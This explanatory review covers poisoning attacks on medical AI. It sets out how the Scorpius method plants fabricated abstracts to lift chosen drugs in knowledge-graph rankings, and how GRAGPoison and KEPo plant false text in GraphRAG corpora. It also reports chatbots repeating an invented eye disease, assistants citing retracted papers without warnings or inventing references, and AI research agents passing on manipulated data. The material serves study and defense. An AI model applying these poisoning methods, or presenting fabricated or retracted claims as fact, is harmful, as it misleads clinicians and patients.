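Researchers who look for new uses of existing drugs often let software read the literature for them. The software extracts facts from millions of abstracts and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as drug, treats, disease. It then ranks the drugs most likely to work against a given disease. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested whether a fabricated abstract could change such a ranking. Their program, Scorpius, lifted 71.3% of drug-disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten with one abstract each. (This is not the group that built M3Att.)

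Earlier attacks on medical graphs added false facts directly to the graph. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), for example, attached them to drugs, because facts about genes and diseases are easier to verify. These attacks require write access to the graph, whereas Scorpius requires only a paper that the graph's builders will collect. Yang and colleagues say nobody had studied this route before.

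### From abstracts to a ranked list of drugs

Yang and colleagues applied the method behind an existing graph, the Global Network of Biomedical Relationships (GNBR), to 3,818,528 papers. One program marks every drug, gene and disease named in an abstract. A second program analyses the grammar of each sentence and finds the shortest chain of words between two of these names. For example, in "brelonaxine strongly inhibits gene G1", the chain runs through "inhibits". GNBR's developers had already sorted such chains into types of relation, partly by hand, so the software looks up the type and adds a link to the graph.

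If sentences give different types of relation between the same two things, the software uses the most common type. But it requires no minimum number of papers, so one sentence can create a link that no genuine abstract supports. The finished graph held 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

Link prediction uses the existing links in a graph to estimate which missing links are likely to be true. Suppose a simple method scores each drug for asthma by the share of its target genes that play a part in asthma. Brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, acts on one gene, which plays no part in asthma. An attacker then publishes an abstract with the false claim that brelonaxine also acts on an asthma gene.

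| Drug | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2 of 3 genes = 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Drug B | 2 of 5 genes = 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Drug C | 1 of 3 genes = 0.33 | 3 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Drug D | 1 of 10 genes = 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Brelonaxine | 0 of 1 gene = 0 | 5 | 1 of 2 genes = 0.50 | 2 |

Brelonaxine moves from fifth place to second even if the abstract doesn't mention asthma. The same false link would raise Drug D's score only from 0.10 to 0.18, because Drug D already has ten genuine links.

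Yang and colleagues used methods that learn an embedding for every node and every type of relation. One of them, DistMult, scores the claim that drug u has relation r to disease v as

score(u, r, v) = u₁·r₁·v₁ + u₂·r₂·v₂ + … + u_d·r_d·v_d

Training adjusts the embeddings until links in the graph score higher than links absent from it. To rank treatments for a disease, the software scores a "treatment" link between each drug and the disease, then sorts the drugs by score. A false link enters the training data, so it shifts the drug's embedding and changes the drug's score for every disease.

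### Testing the links and the extraction separately

Before writing any abstracts, Yang and colleagues added one false direct link between each drug and its target disease. The share of drugs ranked in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. The effect was smaller with ConvE, a prediction method whose nodes share most of their parameters, than with two other methods, DistMult and ComplEx.

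They then tested whether crude false text could produce a link. For each of 2,000 unconnected drug-disease pairs, they took a random genuine abstract and replaced its drug and disease with the pair. Each of four extraction programs, including GNBR's, accepted the false relation for at least 30% of the pairs. The figure was still at least 20% after a language model replaced 60% of the words to evade plagiarism software. But the altered text no longer read like human writing, and even lightly edited copies of real abstracts failed for most pairs.

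### How Scorpius chooses a relation and writes the abstract

Scorpius first selects the false relation to state. A direct claim that the drug treats the disease may look suspicious, so the candidates also include links among 20 nodes near the drug and 20 near the disease. Scorpius discards links that already exist and combinations that never occur in the graph, then gives each remaining link two scores.

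The poisonous score estimates how much a false link m would help the target link t, without retraining the model for every candidate:

poisonous score = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

Here L measures how badly the embeddings fit a link, ∇L is the direction in which that misfit grows fastest, and H describes how sharply the total misfit curves. The score is high when the changes that make the false link fit also make the target link fit. The concealing score measures how plausible the false link already is under the prediction model. Scorpius converts both scores to probabilities, multiplies them and picks the link with the highest product.

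The program next finds a genuine sentence that expresses the same type of relation, puts the new names into it and has ChatGPT expand it into an abstract. ChatGPT doesn't always keep the sentence, and without it the extraction software may find no link. BioBART, a smaller biomedical language model, therefore rewrites the text around the words the software needs. Scorpius makes two versions and keeps the one with the lower perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its wording a higher probability.

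### What a single abstract achieved

In the main test, Yang and colleagues paired each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, with five randomly chosen diseases, giving 400 pairs. For each pair, they added one abstract to the collection and reran extraction and ranking.

The top 1,000 is roughly the top 6% of the graph's drugs, so the 71.3% figure appears to describe drugs that already ranked fairly high for the disease. It does not give the odds for a drug that starts in 9,000th place. The different starting point may also explain why the figure is higher than the 64.3% for links added directly, even though adding links directly should be harder to beat. The main text doesn't state how strict the filter was when the researchers measured the 71.3%.

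Scorpius did better than unedited ChatGPT output, whether from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which shows that the rewriting step matters. It did almost as well as adding the chosen link directly, which Yang and colleagues treat as the upper limit for any text.

A second task was to make a drug more prominent across the whole graph, as measured by PageRank, a score that is high when many important nodes point to the drug. One abstract achieved much less than a directly added link. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 did about as well as Scorpius but cost nearly ten times as much. Of the ten drugs that gained most from directly added links, four needed only four links to reach the top ten.

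Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, as the Drug D example suggests. Larger graphs with more kinds of nodes were harder to manipulate, though Scorpius still worked on one with 120,000 nodes when the filter was lenient. For many of these comparisons, the main text gives p-values, which indicate that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance but don't measure how many places a drug moved.

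A graph built from bioRxiv preprints was more vulnerable than a MEDLINE graph with the same number of nodes. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to peer review. But the preprints came from a single year, while the MEDLINE graph was trimmed from one built from millions of papers. The preprint graph therefore probably had far fewer links per node, which alone could explain the difference.

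### Detection tests and filters

Yang and colleagues' main defense filters out links that look implausible, at a low, medium or high setting. Drugs still rose substantially at the low and medium settings. The high setting blocked most of the effect, but it also removed many genuine links and made the predictions worse. The test was difficult for the filter because Scorpius chose only links that the filter would accept. A real attacker might know less about the filter.

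The second defense used GPT-4 to judge the text, and 78.2% of the fabricated abstracts passed even its strict setting. Human evaluators could not easily distinguish Scorpius's abstracts from manually written ones. The paper's summary also cites low perplexity as a sign that people would miss the fakes, but perplexity only measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. A pharmacologist could also question the claim in an abstract that looks human-written.

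Operators could also ignore any link that rests on a single paper. This would stop an attacker who plants one abstract, but it would also discard many true facts about rare diseases and new drugs, because a single paper may be the only evidence for them.

### From a fabricated paper to a patient

Yang and colleagues added the abstracts to their own copy of the literature and published none of them. Publishing them would be slightly harder, because journals and preprint servers expect a full paper and Scorpius writes only the abstract. But language models can write the rest, and paper mills already sell complete fraudulent articles. Posting a preprint is easier than publishing in a journal, and fake preprints have gone online, as the next section describes. However, a graph built only from MEDLINE would leave out most preprints.

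The extraction software also has to find the false relation. An attacker can test an attack on GNBR beforehand because its data are public, but not on a company's private graph. Many graphs in use also draw on more than abstracts. *KGML-xDTD*, a system that predicts which diseases a drug might treat, uses a graph with about 6.4 million nodes and 39.3 million links from 70 sources, some of them curated by experts. That is about a hundred times as many nodes as in the graph Scorpius attacked. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the larger graph would be harder to manipulate, but they did not test a graph near that size.

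Even a successful attack produces only a hypothesis that a drug might work. *A Literature-Based Knowledge Graph Embedding Method for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities* (Sosa, Derry and colleagues, 2020) used GNBR to suggest existing drugs for rare diseases. The system in *Biomedical Text Link Prediction for Drug Discovery* used nearly 30 million abstracts to rank thousands of possible COVID-19 drugs, and people then checked its predictions. Laboratory work and trials would normally follow. A false prediction is therefore more likely to waste money and time than to injure a patient, although a company could cite the ranking as independent support for its drug.

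Yang and colleagues expect substantial real-world harm because drug companies use such graphs, but they give no case in which a ranking alone changed treatment. A researcher who looked up the evidence for a surprising prediction might find that it rested on one paper. This safeguard is weaker if software looks up the evidence instead. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) planted altered datasets on five non-medical topics for AI research agents to find. The agents reported the false finding without a caveat in 49.56% of 450 runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6%. With a required audit of where the data came from, the attack never fully succeeded.

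### When a graph supplies the answer

In graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, a language model reads the corpus in advance, extracts the things it names and their relations, and writes a short description of each. It also groups closely linked items and summarises each group. A local search fetches the items and relations that best fit a question, while a global search uses the group summaries. The generator then answers from this material, and the answer reaches the reader without any laboratory test.

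This design weakens the attack by Zou and colleagues, which joins a copy of the question to a false answer. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model may leave out the false claim during extraction, or keep the true version if both appear together. The search also favours items with many links, and a newly invented one has few. However, attackers can adapt. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on medical questions in *GraphRAG under Fire* and the later *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

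| Study | Attack | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Zou and colleagues' attack | 69.5% | 58.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | GRAGPoison | Not reported | 75.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Zou and colleagues' attack | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | GRAGPoison | 69.9% | 28.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | KEPo | 71.2% | 63.2% |

The two studies differ on how much protection a graph gives. For the older attack, the success rate fell by 11 percentage points in one and 57 in the other. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer, including mistakes that GraphRAG might have made anyway, while Chen and colleagues counted only the answer the attacker chose. This scoring difference explains little of the gap for GRAGPoison, which still succeeded 73.8% of the time when Liang and colleagues counted only the attacker's chosen answer. The question sets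 probably matter more. Liang and colleagues wrote questions that depend on two linked facts, and GRAGPoison targets facts that several questions share.

Suppose an enzyme called E1 breaks down brelonaxine. One doctor asks which drugs interfere with brelonaxine, and another asks which genetic test to order before prescribing it. Both answers depend on the enzyme, so a false statement that E2 breaks it down could make both wrong. In Liang and colleagues' tests, each false relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average. The GRAGPoison attack adds supporting claims for the false relation, which give it more links and a higher rank. It also presents the falsehood as a recent change and gives a reason for it. On medical questions, removing the reason lowered the attack's success rate by about 11 points.

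KEPo, an attack by Chen and colleagues, goes further by using an invented history that leads from the true fact to the false one. A planted text might start with brelonaxine's correct dose of 5 mg, describe an imaginary trial and end with a new dose of 50 mg. The true dose connects the text to genuine parts of the graph, and the dates make the false dose look current. Medicine seems especially vulnerable to this method because real recommendations change. Among questions that GraphRAG had answered correctly without the attack, KEPo succeeded on 50.5% with local search. Its overall success rate with global search was 43.3%.

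Common defenses did little. Rewording the question, telling the model to ignore commands in retrieved text, and scanning for suspicious wording each lowered KEPo's 43.3% success rate by less than half a percentage point. The last two mainly target commands, which KEPo's texts don't contain. Liang and colleagues found that perplexity could not distinguish false texts written by GPT-4o from genuine ones. Letting the generator use its own medical knowledge lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by about six percentage points.

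Labeling each source with a trustworthiness rating worked better. On general-knowledge questions, this cut GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. But Liang and colleagues knew which texts were false and gave them the lower rating. A fabricated abstract in an indexed journal would probably get the same rating as the genuine ones around it.

Some attacks change existing text instead of adding new text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that altering less than 0.05% of a corpus cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50%. An attacker might be able to do this on a wiki, but few people can edit a published abstract.

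Other assistants search a ready-made graph, so an attacker has to add false facts to the graph. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to general-knowledge graphs in *RAG Safety*, building the false facts only from items and relation types already in the graph. The search fetched at least one false fact for more than 90% of the attacked questions, though the generators didn't always use it. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also easier to mislead. Anyone can add facts to an open graph such as Wikidata, but curated medical databases restrict who can write to them, so some developers use them to check answers.

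## An invented eye disease that chatbots repeated

Most of the researchers described so far planted false text in their own copy of a corpus, but a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put it on the public internet. In spring 2024 they posted two blog entries and two preprints about bixonimania, a disease they had invented, in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. Within weeks, four commercial chatbots were describing the disease as real. The experiment shows that a few documents can be enough to mislead a chatbot on a subject that nobody else has written about. It did not test whether so few could displace a well-documented fact.

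### From blog posts to a medical journal

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her medicine and psychology students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she invented a university and a researcher because such sources carry weight. She mentioned the disease on several kinds of site to make it look credible. She expected some filter to keep out the preprints, since almost anyone can post one.

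The blog posts went up in mid-March 2024 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Two preprints by invented authors followed on the server Preprints.org, which received the first on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), describes software that supposedly recognises the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May, two days after submission, and reports a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light made the eyelids pinker.

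The team filled both papers with signs of a hoax. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* includes the remark "this entire paper is made up". The disease's name ends in "-mania", a suffix that belongs to psychiatry, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The funding is credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and in the April preprint the team thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The trial enrolled "fifty made-up individuals" and found a stronger effect in skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red.

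Few of these signs appear in the abstracts. The April abstract includes the 92% accuracy, a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000 and the wrong wavelengths, but no jokes. The May abstract adds the odd skin types. A system that stores only abstracts, or splits papers into passages, could therefore retrieve the claims without the admission that they were invented. This may have helped the hoax, but it is unknown which parts of the text the chatbots received.

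Some human readers missed the signs too. In November 2024, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones reported 3.1. In discussing this result, Banchhor and colleagues call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the May preprint. Their patients' skin was brown, brownish black or bluish grey, not the pink attributed to bixonimania.

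Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease more credible to chatbots, but in the interview she doesn't compare their answers before and after it. According to a post in the newsletter AI Central, also titled *Bixonimania*, Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after the journal Nature contacted it. Nature published its own report on the hoax on 7 April. On 10 April, Preprints.org withdrew the trial preprint, *Bixonimania*, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the other preprint.

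### What the chatbots answered

Three accounts based on Nature's report give the chatbots' answers: Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, and the Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026).

| Chatbot | Answer in spring 2024 | What it shares with the planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Bixonimania is an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" | Rarity |
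| Google Gemini | Too much blue light causes it, and patients should see an ophthalmologist | Cause |
| Perplexity | One person in 90,000 has it | Exact prevalence |
| ChatGPT | Told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it | Symptoms |

Some of these answers are better evidence than others that a chatbot used the planted texts. When a user asks about an unknown term, a chatbot may answer as if the term were real, as models often did with Omar and colleagues' invented tests and signs. Copilot may have done the same, since "rare" is a safe guess for an unfamiliar disease. Perplexity is very unlikely to have guessed one in 90,000, a figure in the abstract of the April preprint. The figure may also have been in the first blog post, whose title was a question about how many people suffer from bixonimania.

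Smithsonian magazine reports that chatbots sometimes mentioned bixonimania in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that didn't name the disease. If nobody had used the word earlier in the conversation, these answers are also strong evidence that the chatbots got it from the planted texts or from something based on them, because a chatbot is very unlikely to invent the same word by chance.

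The experiment had no control condition. The team could have invented a second, equally plausible disease and posted nothing about it. If the chatbots had described both diseases equally readily when asked about them by name, the posts would have made no difference to those answers. Asking about bixonimania before the first blog post would also have provided a comparison. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports how many questions the team asked or how often a chatbot expressed doubt, so the case provides no answer change rate to compare with those from the laboratory studies.

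It is also hard to tell whether the chatbots learned the falsehood in training or fetched it from the web. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But the dates suggest that the earliest answers came from a web search. To Vima dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, two days before the server received the first preprint, so Copilot can't have used either preprint. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so if the answer drew on the team's texts at all, it almost certainly drew on blog posts that Copilot had just fetched.

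None of the three accounts reports whether any answer cited a source. Citations could have shown whether the other chatbots also used a web search. Perplexity is built around web search and normally lists its sources, so a search is the most likely explanation for its answer too.

No one knows how many people received such an answer. In May 2026, a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As AI Central points out, 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many health queries of all kinds ChatGPT receives each day. (The same post elsewhere gives it as a number of people.)

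Osmanovic Thunström's tests suggest that few patients would have come across the disease by accident. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

### A new term has no competition

Her tests also show how much it matters whether genuine pages compete with the planted ones. Many genuine pages describe red or pink eyelids, so a search for the symptoms returns mostly true text. But in April 2024, a search for "bixonimania" could find the word only in the team's texts or in texts that repeated them.

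Keyword search makes this advantage especially large. BM25, the word-matching method, gives each word in a question a weight that grows with its rarity. In a common version, the weight is

w = ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of one million documents, a word that appears in 10,000 of them has a weight of 4.6, while a word that appears in only four has a weight of 12.3. Those four documents would take the top places in almost any search that includes the word. A retriever based on embeddings may handle an unfamiliar word less well, but the rest of the question, about eyelids and blue light, would still match the planted texts.

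The other search results would be about real eye conditions and would not contradict the false documents, because people don't write articles to refute a disease they have never heard of. In Amirshahi and colleagues' tests, a true document restored some of the accuracy that GPT-4.1 had lost to a false one. For bixonimania, chatbots had no such document to retrieve and no correct information from training.

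A careful model could still have detected how little evidence there was. A disease that affects one person in 90,000 would have about 90,000 patients worldwide, and it would normally have been documented in more than two preprints and some blog posts. But a model that rejected every condition with so few sources would also reject real ones that doctors have only just described.

Replacing an established fact differs from inventing a disease because the false pages have to compete with true ones. Suppose an attacker wants chatbots to give the starting dose of brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, as 50 mg. The drug label, trial reports and pharmacy websites all give 5 mg, and four false pages would have to outrank or outnumber them. When Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight true passages followed by two false ones, it answered every question correctly. The bixonimania experiment therefore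 can't show that a few web pages would change the dose chatbots give for a common drug.

The weakness matters most for subjects that really are new, such as a recently approved drug or a newly named syndrome. According to To Vima, Osmanovic Thunström warns that companies could use this kind of misinformation commercially. A company could, for example, invent a disease that its product treats. The April preprint claims that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light, which a seller of such glasses could cite.

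By 2026, chatbots gave conflicting answers about bixonimania. In retests that Nature reported, Perplexity still described it as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made-up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The outlet later ran its own test with Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. None of them mentioned bixonimania when asked about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes, and all three said it was not a real disease when asked about it directly.

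The improvement may be due to the news coverage, since a search for the term now finds reports of the hoax. It could also be due to newer models or corrections by the developers, and these informal tests can't distinguish between the explanations. About a month after Nature's report, ChatGPT told a Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognise the term, and suggested a typo, internet slang or a joke. Nothing in its answer reflected the coverage, so it probably hadn't searched the web. If so, that version had not learned to treat bixonimania as a real disease, although the preprints had been online for almost two years. This is only one answer, but it is consistent with the view that the earliest answers came from a search.

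### Objections to posting false medical papers

Researchers who post false medical text in public can't control who reads it, and patients who ask a chatbot about their eyes have not agreed to take part in an experiment. The April preprint put these patients at some risk by claiming that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, which can be an infection that needs treatment. A reader who believed this might have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor, although Gemini's advice to consult an ophthalmologist would have limited the harm. Banchhor and colleagues also lost an article about 250 real patients because of the hoax, but they share the blame because they cited a trial whose title ended in "an r-BS design", a sign that it was fake.

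Osmanovic Thunström replies that the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Hindustan Times reports that the experiment had ethics oversight. She also argues that people with malicious aims may already be using the same method, which is a reason to expose it.

Using a mild, invented condition is a good defense of the experiment. The jokes are a weaker one, because the experiment worked only if software and readers missed them. Its length is harder to justify. Chatbots were repeating the disease by April 2024, but the preprints stayed online until 2026. The extra time showed that a journal would cite one of them, but it also exposed more people to the false claims. A hoax about an invented town would have been safer, but it could not have shown whether chatbots check medical claims more strictly than other claims.

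A falsehood labelled as a joke can later be presented as fact. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal Medicine about a man whose heart was in his abdomen. The report copied an April Fools' joke from a decade earlier, and its author has admitted that it was fake.

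## Retracted and fraudulent papers already in the literature

Osmanovic Thunström's team filled its papers with signs of a hoax, but the medical literature also contains thousands of unreliable papers that look serious. Some come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent articles, and others result from honest error. A journal that discovers the problem may retract (formally withdraw) the article, but the text usually stays online, and AI assistants often repeat it without a warning. When researchers tested nine free assistants in mid-2025, the best one handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. Three tools designed for research handled none of them fully correctly.

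Unlike planted passages, retracted and fraudulent papers were not written to match a chosen question. They don't copy the user's words to rank higher, so which answers they affect is largely a matter of chance. But most have passed peer review, and they read like any other article. Xian and colleagues' filter, which looks for embeddings that point toward a question, would have little to detect. Public databases list the papers that journals have retracted, so checking sources against them works better here than against planted text.

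### Why retracted papers stay in search collections

Journals keep retracted articles online so that the scientific record stays complete. On 29 September 2026, *Cancer Biology & Therapy* retracted a 2019 article on bone cancer over doubts about its images and methods. In its *Statement of Retraction* (2026), the journal said the article would remain online.

A retraction notice is often a separate document. When the publisher Hindawi retracted a paper on diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans, it published the notice, *Retracted* (2023), with its own identifier. A RAG system may store the article and the notice as unrelated passages. A question about the findings then matches the article, which describes them, better than the notice, which gives only general grounds such as manipulated peer review. As a result, the generator receives the claim without the retraction notice.

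A journal can mark its own version of a retracted paper, but not the copies that authors post on preprint servers and other websites. Publishers also use different labels, such as "retracted", "erratum" and "expression of concern", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). Even if an article is perfectly marked, a system that stored its passages before the retraction and has not updated them since won't have the retraction mark. A user may also upload a saved PDF of a retracted paper, which bypasses the system's corpus, as the librarian Aaron Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*.

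### How many unreliable papers there are

*Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.5% to 2% of all scientific papers published in 2022 closely resemble paper-mill products, though resemblance does not prove fraud. At PubMed's current rate of growth, the same share would mean 15,000 to 20,000 suspect articles a year. The share in medicine may be higher, since retractions are more common there than in other fields. The paper also cites a finding that over a fifth of new medical articles have problems that could lead to retraction. That figure calls for more caution, because the paper lists the study behind it among methods that apply simple rules, such as checking authors' affiliations.

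Journals have retracted far fewer papers than these estimates imply. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, merged the database of Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, with records from the citation index Scopus. In August 2024, the merged list held 56,705 articles from all fields that journals had retracted or that had raised concerns. At the estimated rate, suspect medical papers would reach that total in three to four years. Retractions can also come in large batches, as in 2023, when Hindawi's journals retracted about 8,000 papers from paper mills.

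Predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish their papers with little or no real review. Such journals also have little reason to investigate papers after publication, so false ones may never receive a retraction notice. The number of these papers an assistant can retrieve depends on which journals its corpus includes.

A false trial can also reach an answer through a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Suppose three honest trials test brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, in asthma. Each has 200 patients, and the drug raises the share who improve by 2, 0 and 1 percentage points. A fabricated trial with 600 patients reports a gain of 20 points. If the reviewers weight each trial by its size, the combined gain is

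(200 × 2 + 200 × 0 + 200 × 1 + 600 × 20) / 1,200 = 10.5 points

A meta-analysis that includes a fabricated trial reports an estimate of 10.5 points, compared with 1 point without the trial. If a journal later retracts the trial, the meta-analysis still reports 10.5 points until someone corrects it, and a guideline may rely on that figure. An assistant that removes the retracted trial from its corpus can therefore still repeat a result that depends on it.

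### Nine assistants and 15 retracted articles

The broadest test of how assistants handle retracted papers is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) in May 2026. It used the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, including an early trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on bowel disease and developmental disorders in children.

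The researchers asked five questions about each article. In the first two, they gave only its keywords and asked for an overview of publications and a list of relevant articles. In the others, they gave the title and authors and asked for a summary, the article's retraction status, and the reason for any retraction. They asked every question twice and started a new chat for each article. Two of the researchers scored the answers as right or wrong, and they did not count a vague description such as "controversial" as a warning.

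| Assistant | All five answers right | Retracted article in overview or list without a warning | Score changed when question was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 75 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 75 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 17 of 75 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
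| SciSpace (research tool) | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 75 |
| ScienceOS (research tool) | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
| Consensus (research tool) | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 19 of 75 |

The researchers analysed OpenEvidence, an assistant for health professionals, separately because it covers only medical literature. It did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. Its answers were fully correct for 2 of 13 articles, according to the abstract of Labenbacher and colleagues' preprint. This may be the most worrying result for patients, since doctors use OpenEvidence for clinical questions.

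The main score is strict because one wrong answer out of five counts as failure, so a research tool can score zero even if it is sometimes right. SciSpace, for example, either omitted or flagged the retracted article in 7 of 15 overviews. The overview score is lenient because an assistant that never finds the article gets the same credit as one that recognises the retraction. Copilot's good result could therefore just reflect a shorter list of papers. To check this, the researchers added a control group of articles that had not been retracted, which the assistants found in up to 90% of cases. But the researchers ran this check later, with newer versions of the assistants.

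The ranking is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 articles. Even if they were a random sample, ChatGPT 5's score would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%. The gap between general and research tools is clearer, since general tools gave 36 fully correct sets of answers out of 90 and research tools gave none out of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several research tools search fixed databases that their operators rarely update with retraction records. They did not test this explanation, and their design can't show whether an assistant failed to retrieve the notice or retrieved it and ignored it.

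ChatGPT 4 supplied keywords for articles that had none, which may have favoured the ChatGPT models. The study covers only free versions from June to September 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models. Still, the questions were easier than an ordinary clinical query in one respect, because two of them mentioned retraction, which a doctor asking whether a treatment works would not do.

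### Questions built from retracted papers

Two smaller studies based their questions on the content of retracted papers. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell articles into questions of the form "Which study concludes that …?" and put them to three chatbots.

| Result | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
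| Answer relied on a retracted article | 74 of 93 | 69 of 93 | 1 of 93 |
| Answer mentioned the retraction | 46 of 93 | 32 of 93 | 0 of 93 |
| Answer contained an invented reference | 5 of 93 | 15 of 93 | 82 of 93 |

The paper also gives a figure of 53 for Grok 3's use of retracted articles, but this must be a mistake, because Grok 3 and ChatGPT both used the same retracted article for 59 questions.

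Each question asked for a particular study, and the right answer was the retracted one, so the high numbers in the first row are not failures in themselves. The failures are the answers that lacked a warning, which were 28 of ChatGPT's 74 and 37 of Grok 3's 69. DeepSeek looks safest only because it could hardly find any papers. When Yao and colleagues asked about 20 articles that had not been retracted, DeepSeek invented references for all 20.

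The other study, by a team that included Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee, used 21 retracted papers on cancer imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, GPT-4o's answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues cite this study for a rate above 70%, which doesn't match these counts.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. The company behind Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers. This informal comparison is the best evidence here that filtering out retracted papers helps. It also suggests that Consensus's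 zero in the JMIR study, which used the July version, may be out of date.

### What a model remembers and what it could look up

An assistant can get information about a retraction from its model's training data or by looking it up when a user asks a question. The training data can't include retractions that happened after it was collected, and models recall even older ones poorly.

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini mentions retractions when the prompt doesn't ask about them. They chose the 217 retracted or questioned articles that had attracted the most attention online, so that the model was most likely to have information about them. They gave it each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received relatively high scores. Of 219 articles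 that the researchers checked by hand, 153 had been retracted or withdrawn outright, and most of the others had corrections, replacements or expressions of concern.

A quality rating is an indirect test, so Thelwall and colleagues also extracted 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out articles retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since their findings may be sound. About two-thirds of the model's answers affirmed the claims.

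*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles and asked whether each had been retracted. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B denied the retraction in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B in 88%. Their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the supplied text, which suggests that they relied on that text rather than their training data. When they did recognise a retraction, the detailed reasons they gave for it were usually wrong.

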